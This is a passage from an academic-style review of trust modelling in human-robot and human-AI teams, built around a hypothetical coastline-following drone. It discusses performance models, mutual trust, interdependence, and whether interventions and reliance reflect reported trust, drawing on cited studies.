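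The later estimators do little to fill this gap. One of Campagna and colleagues' measures, legibility, uses the curve of the robot's path to estimate how clearly its movement shows where it is heading. This covers whether a person can read the robot's immediate goal, which is part of mutual understanding, but not whether the robot means well. The first questionnaire in Alzahrani and colleagues' study includes the statement "I suspect hidden motives in others", but this statement refers to other people and affects only the model's starting value.

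In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) review 101 models from 2013 to 2023 and argue that models of trust must move beyond "static, performance-based metrics". They want models to represent reciprocity, the repair of lost trust, and social signals, because people judge robots partly as they judge each other. OPTIMo updates its estimate every few seconds, so it is hardly static, but the rest of the criticism applies to it. The argument comes from research on trust between people, so it is a reason to add these factors to a model, but not evidence that they would make its predictions more accurate.

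## The case for including intentions and mutual understanding

Some researchers argue that even a model as elaborate as OPTIMo leaves out much of what people need to know about a teammate: what it is trying to do, why it just did something odd, what it expects of them, and whether it can rely on them. The supervisor who suspects the manufacturer of collecting reef images wants to know the drone's purpose, and data on how well it follows the shore won't reveal that purpose.

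### Past success and new situations

A machine's past results don't determine what it will do somewhere new. Along most of the Barbados shore, the drone behaved as if it could recognise land, but it would have behaved the same way if it could recognise only blue water and treated everything else as land. These two descriptions lead to different predictions only over something pale and shallow. Past results can also fail to reveal a machine's aims. A drone built to follow the shore and a drone built to photograph any reef it comes across would have identical records until they reached a reef.

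Performance-based models could use a separate record for each type of terrain. This would help, but someone would have to decide which types matter. The software may treat a reef in bright sun more like a sandbar than like a reef under cloud, and that can't be seen from a list of successes and failures, so whoever sorts the results has to use some idea of how the software works.

Psychologists call such an idea a mental model, an internal picture of a system that a person can use to predict its behavior. In *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) argue that whether people trust a robot appropriately depends more on their mental model of its abilities and limits than on its actual reliability. In one study they cite, people assumed that a robot that spoke Chinese knew more Chinese landmarks than one that spoke English. In another, a robot's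 errors lowered ratings of its service less when people had been warned about its limitations.

An experiment in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger support. Participants supervised four simulated drones that identified targets. For some participants, all four drones were always right; for others, one was right only 70% of the time. Participants who had no information about the drones' accuracy gave them trust ratings that did not differ significantly, even when one was faulty. Participants who knew the accuracy trusted the faulty drone much less. They also trusted the other three drones less than participants with four perfect drones did, although those three had made no mistakes.

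A formula that used only each drone's own record would predict the same trust in every drone with a perfect record, so it would miss both effects. But the informed participants learned about performance, so the experiment shows that beliefs about a machine can matter as much as its results without showing that this holds for beliefs about its intentions.

Knowing a system's intentions helps people predict its behavior. A supervisor who knows that the drone is meant to survey the outer coast can guess which branch it will take at an unfamiliar river mouth. Ososky and colleagues note that a person can trust a robot's intentions without trusting its ability, or the reverse. A good prediction has to account for both, because a drone meant to follow the outer coast may still mistake a reef for the shore.

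### What the machine needs from the person

Xu's drone obeys every command, which amounts to trusting its supervisor completely. A supervisor who has looked away won't correct the drone, and one who steers the wrong way will send it the wrong way. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) considers a car that instructs its driver and, unlike the drone, takes control when it detects danger. To decide when to take control, the car's software must estimate whether the driver will drive safely and follow its instructions.

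Centeio Jorge's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, calls such an estimate artificial trust. It gives the example of a small rescue robot that finds a survivor under rubble and must choose which rescuer to summon. The robot's software could compare each rescuer's strength, speed when carrying someone, and willingness to go to that spot.

Research on explaining machines to people addresses only half of mutual understanding. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin et al., 2026) points out that such explanations often improve the person's model of the machine while the machine keeps no model of the person. This gap matters only if the machine can act on such a model. For example, an estimate of its supervisor's attention is of little use to a drone that always obeys, unless the drone can also sound an alarm, slow down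 or return home.

### Who depends on whom

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues start from the work itself and ask where each side needs the other. In their account of interdependence, which Centeio Jorge's dissertation uses, a dependency is *hard* if the job requires both parties and *soft* if help is optional but useful. Their method, Coactive Design, has designers list the parts of a job and record what each party can contribute. Here is a simplified, made-up list for the coastline drone:

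| Part of the job | Drone | Supervisor | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an open beach | Can manage alone | Can correct small drifts | Soft |
| Crossing a pale reef | May mistake it for land | Can recognise it and steer | Hard |
| Seeing the shore from above | Carries the camera | Needs its pictures | Hard |

In the last row, the supervisor depends on the drone even while flying it by hand. Handing control to the supervisor doesn't end the need for trust, because a supervisor who doubts the drone's pictures can't steer by them.

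Lindley and colleagues summarise three things that Coactive Design requires for joint work. *Observability* means that each party can tell what the other is doing, *predictability* means that each can anticipate what the other will do, and *directability* means that each can influence the other. The Barbados aircraft lacked directability because its operator could not correct its course and then hand control back.

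With all three, a supervisor can work well with a drone even if they distrust it over reefs. However, Centeio Jorge observes that the Coactive Design table mainly covers what each party can do and leaves out whether it is willing to do it. Interdependence is therefore a good reason to model mutual understanding but a weaker reason to model goodwill.

### Appropriate mutual trust in symbols

Centeio Jorge and colleagues set out formally what it would mean for a person and a machine to trust each other by the right amount. They write h for the human and a for the artificial agent, and use three other symbols:

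- TWₐ(h) is the machine's actual trustworthiness toward this person, and TWₕ(a) is the person's actual trustworthiness toward this machine.
- Bₕ(…) is what the person believes about whatever is in the brackets, and Bₐ(…) is the machine's stored estimate of it.
- T(h, a) is the person's trust in the machine, and T(a, h) is the machine's artificial trust in the person.

Trust is defined as a belief about trustworthiness, so T(h, a) = Bₕ(TWₐ(h)) and T(a, h) = Bₐ(TWₕ(a)). Appropriate mutual trust then requires several matches, which the sign ≡ indicates:

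| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| Bₕ(TWₐ(h)) ≡ TWₐ(h) | The person trusts the machine as much as it deserves |
| Bₐ(TWₕ(a)) ≡ TWₕ(a) | The machine's estimate of the person is correct |
| Bₐ(Bₕ(TWₐ(h))) ≡ Bₕ(TWₐ(h)) | The machine's estimate of how much the person trusts it is correct |
| Bₐ(TWₐ(h)) ≡ TWₐ(h) | The machine's estimate of its own trustworthiness is correct |

The nested belief in the third row can change what the machine should do. Suppose the drone deserves a trust of 0.7 over reefs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimates this correctly. The supervisor's trust is too high, at 0.9, but the drone's software estimates it at 0.5. The software would then try to reassure the supervisor when it should warn them.

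None of these conditions requires high trust. A drone that performs poorly and a careless supervisor meet the first two if each expects little of the other. Accordingly, one of the propositions accompanying Centeio Jorge's dissertation is that high mutual trust helps a team only when it is appropriate.

The definition also makes trustworthiness depend on who is trusting. Xu thought that removing everything that varies from person to person would leave an objective measure of trustworthiness. Centeio Jorge and colleagues treat only ability as independent of the person trusting. Benevolence is goodwill toward a particular person, and they define integrity as having values similar to that person's and prioritizing them similarly. A car that always stops to help at accidents may have more integrity for one passenger than for another who is in a hurry.

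The machine calculates its trust in a person as a weighted sum of its estimates of these three qualities for a given task and environment. Suppose it estimates the person's ability at 0.9, benevolence at 0.5 and integrity at 0.8, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its artificial trust is then 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.16 = 0.76. If the person's actual trustworthiness is 0.6, the machine overtrusts them.

The benevolence estimate may depend on how much the person seems to trust the machine, because in the paper such trust counts as a sign of goodwill. This makes some sense in the car, where someone who trusts the instructions is more likely to follow them. It could backfire for the drone, because a careful supervisor who rightly distrusts the software over reefs would look less benevolent, and so less trustworthy, exactly where the drone most needs help.

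The paper also suggests that a machine could adjust a person's trust by changing its own trustworthiness, "or simply how it lets the human perceive it". If a drone explains a sensible manoeuvre that looked foolish, the person's trust moves closer to what the drone deserves. If the drone only sounds more confident, trust may move further from it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues didn't test their conditions or explain how either side forms its beliefs, so the definition sets a goal for researchers without a method for reaching it.

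### Whether the person can, and whether they will

Centeio Jorge's dissertation argues that a short fixed list of qualities, such as ability, benevolence and integrity, isn't enough for such an estimate, because the qualities that matter depend on the task. If the task is only to be somewhere on time, punctuality may be the only quality that matters.

To complete a task, a person must be able to do it and must also choose to do it. The dissertation reports that weighing benefits, such as rewards, against drawbacks, such as time and effort, often explains which tasks people choose when working with a machine. If the drone asks for help in a headwind, a skilled pilot who is busy with another job may not help, but a model based only on the pilot's skill would predict that the pilot will.

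Willingness is hard to infer from behaviour, so Centeio Jorge suggests that machines could ask people about their competence and willingness. In one of the studies, participants wanted robots to consider their preferences, but only when the situation was not critical. In urgent or high-stakes work, they cared most about efficiency. For example, a drone drifting toward open sea should probably call whoever can steer it best, regardless of that person's preferences.

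The dissertation warns that artificial trust could also hurt people or undermine their autonomy, because it gives machines the power to distrust them. If a drone's software wrongly rated a supervisor as inattentive and ignored their commands, the supervisor could no longer override it to protect the aircraft.

### Trust that changes on both sides

The formal definition describes a match at one moment. De Visser and colleagues describe how a team might keep that match over time. In what they call mutually adaptive trust calibration, the person and the machine continually adjust their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour toward each other to improve both trust and the team's performance.

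Each party does some of this by watching the other. It predicts how trustworthy the other is, assesses the risk, decides how much to rely on them, and revises the prediction after seeing what happens. De Visser and colleagues call this *passive* calibration. In *active* calibration, a party tries to change the other's trust. The drone might warn its supervisor before a reef, which should lower excessive trust, or explain a past failure whose cause its makers have fixed, which should help restore trust that has fallen too far.

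Their model also includes *relationship equity*, a running balance of the helpful and harmful acts between the two. Unlike a record of successes, it includes social and emotional exchanges. Two drones with identical results could have different balances if one had repeatedly apologised for its errors. It is an open question whether a supervisor would think more highly of a drone for apologising, and this is much easier to imagine with a robot that talks.

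Adjustment on both sides could also go wrong. Another of Centeio Jorge's propositions is that a machine's trust in a person affects that person's trust in the machine. Suppose the drone's software interprets frequent checks as distrust and begins to fly more hesitantly. The supervisor may then check even more often, and trust could fall although neither party's competence had changed. A model that includes only the effect of the drone's flying on the supervisor's trust would miss the drone's response to the supervisor's checks, which caused the decline.

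McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, offer a broader framework, which they adapted from research on human teams. It divides work into *performance episodes*, such as single flights, each with four components:

- **Inputs** are the characteristics of the person, the technology and the setting. The supervisor may know, for example, that the software looks for blue water.
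- **Team processes** are what the two do together, such as planning, monitoring and coordinating. The supervisor checks the software's map as the drone nears a reef.
- **Trust** changes in response to the inputs and processes, and in turn influences them. Here, the supervisor sees the reef labelled as land and loses trust in the drone over reefs.
- **Outputs** are results such as reliance or performance. The supervisor takes over early and the aircraft gets home.

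The outputs then become inputs to the next episode, so the same factor can have different effects at different times. McGrath and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a system's explanations may be critical for building trust early on but matter less for sustaining it later. An equation with one fixed weight for explanations could not represent this change.

However, CHAI-T is a framework for building models and contains no equation that could predict a rating or a takeover. Researchers have to choose the relevant factors for each application, and McGrath and colleagues cite a count of more than 470 that might influence trust in AI. They recommend studying the team and task first, then testing the chosen factors. They also caution that processes from human teams may not apply to teams that include machines.

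### Measuring mutual understanding

A direct test of understanding is to have each side predict what the other will do next. In a made-up example, a supervisor predicts at ten points along a coast whether a drone will stay on course or drift. At the same points, the drone's software predicts whether the supervisor will take over. Neither has access to the other's prediction.

| | Supervisor predicts drone | Software predicts supervisor |
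|---|---|---|
| What happened | Stayed on course 7 times, drifted 3 times | Left it alone 6 times, took over 4 times |
| Correct predictions | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct by always guessing the commoner action | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Prediction score | (8 − 7) ÷ (10 − 7) = 0.33 | (9 − 6) ÷ (10 − 6) = 0.75 |

The score is the share of the possible improvement over simple guessing that the predictor achieved, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect. The software anticipates the supervisor much better than the supervisor anticipates the drone, although the raw figures of 80% and 90% look similar. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

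The choice of test points strongly affects how well predictions reveal a supervisor's understanding of the software. Over an easy beach, a supervisor who thinks the software recognises land will predict its course as well as one who knows it looks for blue water. Their predictions would differ only over a reef or something like it. A high score also doesn't show trust, because a supervisor can get one by correctly predicting failures.

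Researchers can also compare two mental models directly. In a technique called Pathfinder, people rate how closely pairs of concepts, such as "reef" and "takeover", are related. A program turns each person's ratings into a network of the strongest links and calculates how similar the networks are. A drone can't rate concepts, so someone would have to build its network from its software or from its designers' answers. Similar models may also both be wrong. If the supervisor and the software both classify the reef as land, their models match even though the drone still heads out to sea.

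Some programs are designed to infer from people's actions whether their mental models differ. Seo and colleagues (2021), cited by Lindley and colleagues, did this for simulated healthcare teams. The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a program starts with equal probabilities that the supervisor thinks the drone is bound for the lagoon or for the outer beach. A supervisor thinking of the lagoon would steer left 80% of the time, and one thinking of the beach would steer left 20% of the time. If the supervisor steers left, the probability of the lagoon rises from 50% to 80%. The accuracy of this result depends on the accuracy of those two percentages. Seo and colleagues specified the task and the teammates' decision rules in advance, which nobody can do so completely for a real supervisor.

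The easiest way to measure mutual understanding is to ask people how well they and the machine understand each other, but people can be wrong about this. Ososky and colleagues cite evidence that people's confidence in their picture of someone depends on how detailed the picture is, regardless of its accuracy. Fluent software may make the problem worse. In a 2024 study that Lindley and colleagues describe, language models used fewer of the clarifications and acknowledgements that people use to establish that they understand each other, and their output seemed to be written as if that understanding already existed. After such a conversation, a person could rate the mutual understanding highly and still be wrong about what the software was going to do.

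Testing artificial trust means comparing the machine's estimate with what the person does. If the drone's software estimates an 80% chance that a supervisor will respond to an alarm within five seconds, and the supervisor does so for 12 of 20 alarms, the estimate is too high. The comparison gets harder once the machine acts on its estimates. If a drone stops alerting supervisors it rates as inattentive, there is no data on whether they would have responded. A missed alarm also doesn't show whether the supervisor was unable or unwilling to respond.

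### If the machine has no intentions

A sceptic could say that much of this is a category mistake, because a coastline tracker doesn't want anything and so can't mean well or badly. McGrath and colleagues accept that benevolence arguably requires intention and that purely technological systems lack it. The word "teammate" may make this mistake more likely. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports criticism that the language of collaboration can hide the human labour behind AI systems, and adds that calling AI a teammate doesn't show that people will perform well with it.

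One reply is to describe a machine's intentions and understanding without claiming that it has an inner life. Lindley and colleagues say that an agent "understands" some part of the work only in the sense that it maintains representations of the work and acts in line with them. A drone's goal can be the destination stored in its software. A supervisor who knows that destination can predict where the drone will go, but having a goal in this sense doesn't mean the drone has goodwill.

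Goodwill can instead be a quality of the people responsible for the machine, as in Lee and See's concept of *purpose*. The supervisor's suspicion about the reef images is then a belief about a company, and contracts or software records could in principle show whether that belief is justified.

The supervisor may also hold beliefs about a machine's intentions whether or not those beliefs are true. Ososky and colleagues describe experiments in which people attributed intentions to moving triangles, read an automatic door's movement as welcoming or reluctant, and gave a robot vacuum cleaner a personality. People clearly talk about machines this way, but it is less clear that this affects how they rely on them, since someone can call a door reluctant and still expect it to open.

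The sceptic's other objection is harder to answer. A model with three qualities, their weights, and beliefs about beliefs has many more values to estimate than the four in Guo and Yang's Beta model, and there are no known correct values to check the estimates against. Another proposition accompanying Centeio Jorge's dissertation reads, "There is no ground truth for human behaviour models."

Nobody can observe intentions or mutual understanding, but nobody can observe the hidden trust state in OPTIMo either. OPTIMo's defenders judge it by whether it predicts ratings and takeovers, and a model that includes intentions or mutual understanding can be judged the same way. Such a model will tend to fit past data better simply because it has more parameters, so a fair test has to use new supervisors in new situations.

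## Does an intervention show a loss of trust?

OPTIMo and the simpler behavioural measures treat a takeover as a sign that the supervisor's trust is low or falling. Some research supports this. Lee and See conclude that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lewis, Sycara and Walker, 2018) reports that operators switched to manual control more often as their trust fell. But a researcher who infers a loss of trust from a takeover also has to assume that supervisors rarely take over for other reasons, and one who infers high trust from an absence of takeovers has to assume that supervisors who lose trust act on it.

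### Other reasons to intervene or hold back

| Cause | Example with the coastline drone | What a count of interventions would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New goal | The supervisor decides to photograph a lagoon and steers inland | Less trust |
| Self-confidence | The supervisor has become a better pilot and prefers to fly the hard stretches | Less trust |
| Boredom | The supervisor steers along an easy beach for something to do | Less trust |
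| Risk | The supervisor takes over near a cliff because even a rare mistake would destroy the aircraft | Less trust |
| Habit | The supervisor flew by hand for years and still does so at every river mouth | Less trust |
| Rules | The operator's manual requires hand flying near swimmers | Less trust |
| Workload | A second job keeps the supervisor from steering | More trust |
| Unnoticed error | The supervisor is looking away when the drone starts to drift | More trust |

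The effect of workload on how much people depend on automation is fairly well documented. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviews studies that usually found people depended more on automation as their tasks got harder, although a few found the opposite.

Risk affects both whether people take control and how long they keep it. According to Lewis and colleagues, people who have lost trust take longer to switch the automation back on when the stakes are high. The same loss of trust could therefore lead someone to fly by hand briefly over a beach but for longer beside a cliff. Lewis and colleagues also note that when rules require operators to use automation they distrust, the operators sometimes "creatively disable" it. If they can't, the log will show heavy use and no sign of the distrust.

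A supervisor may miss an error because they trust the system. In reports to a US aviation safety database, pilots often blame a failure to monitor on too much trust in the autopilot. A lack of intervention can therefore be evidence of trust, but only if the supervisor could have been watching and chose not to.

Xu ran an experiment that separates some of these causes. Thirty people supervised a simulated drone as it followed country roads, and rated their trust before and after each short session. In one session, the drone suddenly failed for no apparent reason. In another, the task changed at a junction and the supervisor had to steer, because the software couldn't switch to a new target. The instructions included this limitation. Trust fell after the unexplained failure but rose slightly after the junction, where the change did not differ significantly from that in a session without failures.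 People seem not to have blamed the drone for a limitation they already knew about. Simply counting interventions would make both sessions look like evidence against the drone.

### Repeated routes with the same supervisors

One 2014 study provides the best evidence for using interventions to measure trust, and some of the best evidence against it. In that study, which Xu also used to test OPTIMo, 21 robotics researchers supervised flights over the same five stretches of terrain twice.

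Xu tested how well the supervisor's interventions and the software's count of its own failures predicted these ratings. Interventions were strongly related to the ratings (F = 76.2, p far below 0.01), while the failure count was only weakly related (F = 3.02, p = 0.08). F compares the variation that a predictor explains with the variation left over. If both predictors were in the same regression, as the published figures suggest, interventions explained about 27% of the variation that failures left unexplained, and failures explained about 1% of the variation that interventions left unexplained.

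This is good evidence that interventions contain information the software lacks. The software can follow the wrong line without registering a failure, as it did at the Barbados reef, and a supervisor who sees the mistake may take over and give a low rating. But the mistake could explain both the takeover and the rating, so the two would occur together even if trust did not influence the steering.

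Xu then compared each session with its repeat:

| Measure | Change between the two runs | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of interventions | t = 1.49, p = 0.14 | No |
| Net total of "trust gained" and "trust lost" reports | t = −0.43, p = 0.67 | No |
| Trust ratings | t = −4.85, p far below 0.01 | Yes |

Xu concludes that supervisors reacted consistently to similar events while their trust changed with experience. A researcher with only the intervention log would probably have concluded that trust stayed the same.

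The strong relationship and the failed comparison are compatible because they involve different kinds of variation. The regression appears to pool ratings from different people and terrain. Cautious people may steer more and give lower ratings, and a difficult fjord may lead everyone to do both. Comparing a session with its repeat holds the person and terrain constant, so only change over time remains. Interventions may therefore be better at showing which supervisors or routes have low trust than at showing how one supervisor's trust develops. OPTIMo's threshold may explain why. If a supervisor takes over only when trust drops below about 0.8, the log will not show a rise from 0.85 to 0.95.

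The contrast is less clear than the p-values suggest. With 105 pairs of sessions, the t-values imply that the average change was 0.47 standard deviations for ratings and 0.15 for interventions. The interventions may have changed a little, and the opposite signs suggest they moved in the opposite direction to the ratings, as they would if they were linked to trust. Xu also used a one-tailed test for the ratings, which tests for a change in one direction only, and a stricter two-tailed test for the interventions. A one-tailed test in the expected direction would have given a p-value of about 0.07 for the interventions.

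Everyone flew the sessions in the same order, so they had more practice and more experience with the rating scale by the second run. The on-screen score penalised steering, which may have reduced interventions in both runs. The unchanged total of reports is consistent with higher trust after the second run, because the totals would match if trust rose by the same amount during each run.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

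Practice also makes people better at doing the job themselves, which matters if they weigh their trust in the machine against their self-confidence. Lee and Moray's 1994 experiment supported the idea that they do. According to Lewis and colleagues, operators tended to use the automation when their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and to work by hand when it was lower.

Suppose a drone supervisor rates their trust in the drone at 60 and their confidence in their own flying at 55. After a month of flights, trust has risen to 70 and self-confidence to 75. On Lee and Moray's account, the supervisor should now start taking over, even though they trust the drone more than before. Rising self-confidence could also explain the results of Xu's repeated sessions. If it rose along with trust, the difference between the two, and so the rate of interventions, could stay about the same.

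Later results are mixed. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which the difference between trust and self-confidence was the only predictor of reliance on automation. Another experiment, with a higher level of automation, did not reproduce Lee and Moray's result. There, the system's properties influenced trust, while self-confidence depended on the operators' traits and history, such as whether they had been responsible for an accident.

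New experiments by Patton support the idea. In a warehouse-management task, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. In a task of detecting hostile ships, use also depended on how hard people felt they were working. An intervention is therefore better evidence that trust has fallen relative to self-confidence than that it has fallen outright. Workload can also affect the decision to intervene.

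### Following a robot that has failed

People can also keep relying on a machine even after they have good reason not to. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided participants to a meeting room, but guided half of them badly. Minutes later, an alarm sounded and artificial smoke filled the building. All 26 participants followed the robot.

Everyone followed the robot despite its earlier mistakes, but this doesn't establish that the mistakes caused no loss of trust. Some people may have followed it only because they saw no better option. People in a smoky building have little time to think, and they may have assumed that somebody had put the robot there for emergencies, or that its poor guidance to a meeting room was little evidence of how well it could find an exit.

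Other studies suggest that people's reliance on a robot can differ from their trust in it. Lewis and colleagues cite one in which a robot's errors did not affect whether people followed its advice, and another in which errors lowered people's ratings of a robot's reliability and trustworthiness. The contrast could partly reflect differences between the two studies' robots and tasks.

Interviews with students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) show a similar gap within a single study. The students said they had little trust in AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily. The paper attributes this to the social advantages of consulting an AI system rather than an expert. For example, a student who worries about looking foolish in front of a tutor might ask the AI first, even if they doubt its answers.

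### How closely reported trust and reliance agree

Patton pooled 25 published correlations between people's reported trust in automation and how much they used it or agreed with it. The average correlation was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so on average differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in reliance. If trust and reliance both follow bell curves, the more trusting person would also rely more on the automation in about 55% of randomly chosen pairs of people, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

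Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the highest came from only six people. All three from Lee and Moray's 1992 pasteurisation plant were negative (−0.17 to −0.23), yet manual control in that kind of plant became more common as trust fell. These results are compatible because an operator may rely less on the automation whenever their own trust drops, even if the most trusting operators are not its heaviest users. Patton's average covers only differences between people, so it can't show how closely takeovers follow changes in one person's trust over time.

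*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of this review, also describes the average correlation as "quite low". It reports that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence on it. If supervisors respond the same way, a log of takeovers will understate how much their trust changes when the drone is improved.

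Glances may be a better sign of lost trust than takeovers. In Patton's review, trust had an average correlation of −0.31 with monitoring, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. That average comes from only three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from six people.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators managed four simulated tasks at once, with optional automation for each. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. The type of task did predict use, as aviators switched on the automation without prompting in 59 of 68 trials for managing resources but only 24 of 68 for monitoring the system. They also accepted prompts to use it more often when they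 reported a higher workload. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust.

Studies of AI advice report much higher correlations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between people's last trust rating and how often they switched to an AI system's answer. These figures come from pooling everyone's decisions, grouping them by trust level and correlating the group averages, so they are not comparable with Patton's.

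Averaging can make the correlation between trust and behavior much higher than it is across individual decisions. Suppose people make 100 decisions at each of five evenly spaced trust levels, and switch to the AI's answer in 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of them. The five averages form a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. Across the 500 individual decisions, the correlation is only 0.14, because people at every level often do the opposite of what their trust would suggest. Averages like these can help predict how a large group will behave, but they are little help in predicting whether a particular supervisor is about to take over.

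*Adjust for Trust* also found that people accepted more wrong advice when their trust was high and rejected more correct advice when it was low. This supports the idea that trust contributes to both misuse and disuse, even if it predicts individual decisions poorly.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's recommendation. But it also reports negative correlations in each of the three groups that saw different explanations (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Both can be true only if group membership accounts for more than about half of the variation in trust, in agreement with the AI, or in both. A difference in scoring or a reporting error seems more likely, so neither result is reliable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives identical figures but calls the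 trust rating "subjective reliance", which shows how easily researchers treat trust and reliance as interchangeable.

### What a modest correlation can mean

A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that trust has little influence on behaviour. One possibility is noise. People misjudge their own trust, press the wrong button or happen to look away at the wrong moment, and random errors in either measure weaken the correlation between them. The usual correction is:

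observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the behavioural measure)

Here, reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If the true correlation were 0.5 and the reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.32. For them to observe one as low as 0.15, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.3, so 70% of the variation in each measure would be random error. Random error probably explains some of the gap, but it would have to be severe to explain all of it.

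Alternatively, both measures may be accurate, but one captures an attitude and the other an act. In that case, better questionnaires would not raise the correlation. It would rise only if researchers also measured and controlled for the other causes of reliance, such as self-confidence and workload.

The people or machines in a study may also vary too little to reveal a link between trust and reliance. If trust and reliance correlate at 0.5 across all supervisors, the expected correlation falls to about 0.19 in an experiment whose participants vary only a third as much in trust. Ranes and colleagues compared automation that was 70% reliable with automation that was 90% reliable, and suggest that the aviators may have considered both good enough. The evacuation experiment is the extreme case, because everybody followed the robot and so no measure of trust could correlate with following it.

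Each explanation needs a different test. Repeating the same measurement would show how noisy it is. Adding a very unreliable machine would widen the range of trust. Recording self-confidence and workload alongside trust would show whether they explain the remaining differences in behaviour. Most of the studies in Patton's review lack some of this information, so we can't tell from the average of 0.15 which explanation matters most.

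### When the act matters more than the attitude

A defender of behavioural measures could accept all of this and return to the earlier argument that misuse and disuse are behaviours, so safety depends on what operators do rather than on their attitudes. The study of Army aviators gives this argument some support. Ten per cent more use of the automation was associated with an average gain of about one point in task score, but reported trust did not predict use.

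The reply holds when a researcher wants to predict how people will behave under conditions already observed, and the behaviour is common enough to count. If supervisors miss three reefs in ten on their usual route and workload, their employer knows there is a problem without asking how they feel. An automatic barrier that turns the aircraft back 200 metres offshore would help whatever the cause.

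Behaviour logs are less useful when the employer wants to change the behaviour, because they may not show its cause. Two supervisors might have identical logs after missing a reef, one because they trusted the software too much and the other because they were answering the radio. A warning about reefs could help the first, but the second already knows about them and needs someone else to answer the radio.

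Past behaviour is also a poor predictor of future behaviour when conditions change or serious failures are rare. A distrustful supervisor who leaves the drone alone only because they are busy may start taking over constantly once the second job ends. A year of flights along easy beaches gives almost no evidence of what either supervisor would do over a reef.

Distrust can also do harm without leading to a takeover. Patton describes an operator who distrusts a system but has to depend on it. The operator may feel more stress and keep checking the automation, which takes attention away from other work. A log of the drone's control inputs would contain no interventions, even if the supervisor's second job suffered.

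## Do intentions and shared understanding predict what performance does not?

Reported trust only weakly predicts what a supervisor will do, possibly because a single rating combines several beliefs. For example, a supervisor may trust the coastline drone's steering but not its choice of route. If ratings do combine beliefs in this way, a model with separate terms for the drone's ability, its aims, and how well it and the supervisor understand each other should predict decisions better than a model of performance alone.

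Researchers could fit both models to one set of supervisors and use them to predict the decisions of another set. Suppose a model that uses only the drone's successes and failures correctly predicts 70 of 100 new decisions about taking over, while a second model that also uses supervisors' beliefs about the drone's aims predicts 78. A similar difference in a larger sample would be good evidence for the second model. Researchers would need to record the beliefs before the decisions, because someone who has just taken over may describe the drone's aims in a way that justifies doing so. They should also test whether the models predict delegation, interventions or team results, not just other ratings.

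### Delegating to a cautious or a daring drone

Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) ran a partial test of this kind in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*. They recruited 400 people online, who could either let a simulated drone choose where to fly or choose for it. Participants lost points for choosing for the drone, and high scorers could earn a $10 bonus on top of their $3 payment. Half believed that the drone flew itself and half that another player flew it, but the same software made the drone's choices in both groups.

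Each participant worked with one of four drones, which combined high or low capability with a cautious or daring attitude to risk. Capability determined how often a search succeeded in different weather:

| Weather | High capability | Low capability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 66% |
| Rain | 83% | 0% |
| Thunderstorm | 66% | 0% |

The attitude to risk came from a formula for how much the drone valued an outcome o:

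U(o) = (1 − e^(−αo)) ÷ α

The cautious drones had α set to 0.8 and the daring ones to −0.2. Suppose a drone can search one location where it is certain to find four targets, or another where it has a 66% chance of finding six and otherwise finds none. The average number found is almost the same, at 4 and 3.96. With the cautious setting, the certain option is worth 1.20 and the gamble 0.82, so the drone takes the certain option. With the daring setting, they are worth 6.13 and 7.66, so it gambles.

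Participants began with five search missions. In each, they chose their preferred location, predicted the drone's choice and whether it would succeed, and decided whether to delegate. After seeing the result, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the drone was excellent at finding targets in all weather, that it chose the riskier option to find more targets, and that they trusted it overall. The researchers used these ratings to measure inferred capability, inferred intention and trust, respectively.

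Participants then did three mapping missions and three fire-fighting missions without seeing any results, so they had to rely on what they had learned from the searches. Mapping needed the same ability to work in bad weather as the searches but had a different aim, which involved choosing between wide coverage and accuracy. Fire-fighting needed a new ability but involved the same choice between safe and risky options.

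People could judge both capability and risk-taking from the searches. On average, they rated the more capable drones 52 for capability and the less capable ones 29, and they rated the daring drones 66 for risk-taking and the cautious ones 42. Among those who believed they were working with a robot, 53% to 70% correctly identified which of the four types they had, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They were worst at identifying the cautious drone with low capability, perhaps because it chose easy locations and so succeeded more often. A drone's aims can therefore affect its record, which makes the two harder to separate.

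The effect of inferred intention on delegation depended on what the participant wanted. The table gives the chances of delegating a search or fire-fighting mission, calculated from the published regression for a drone with a capability rating of 52 and an otherwise typical participant.

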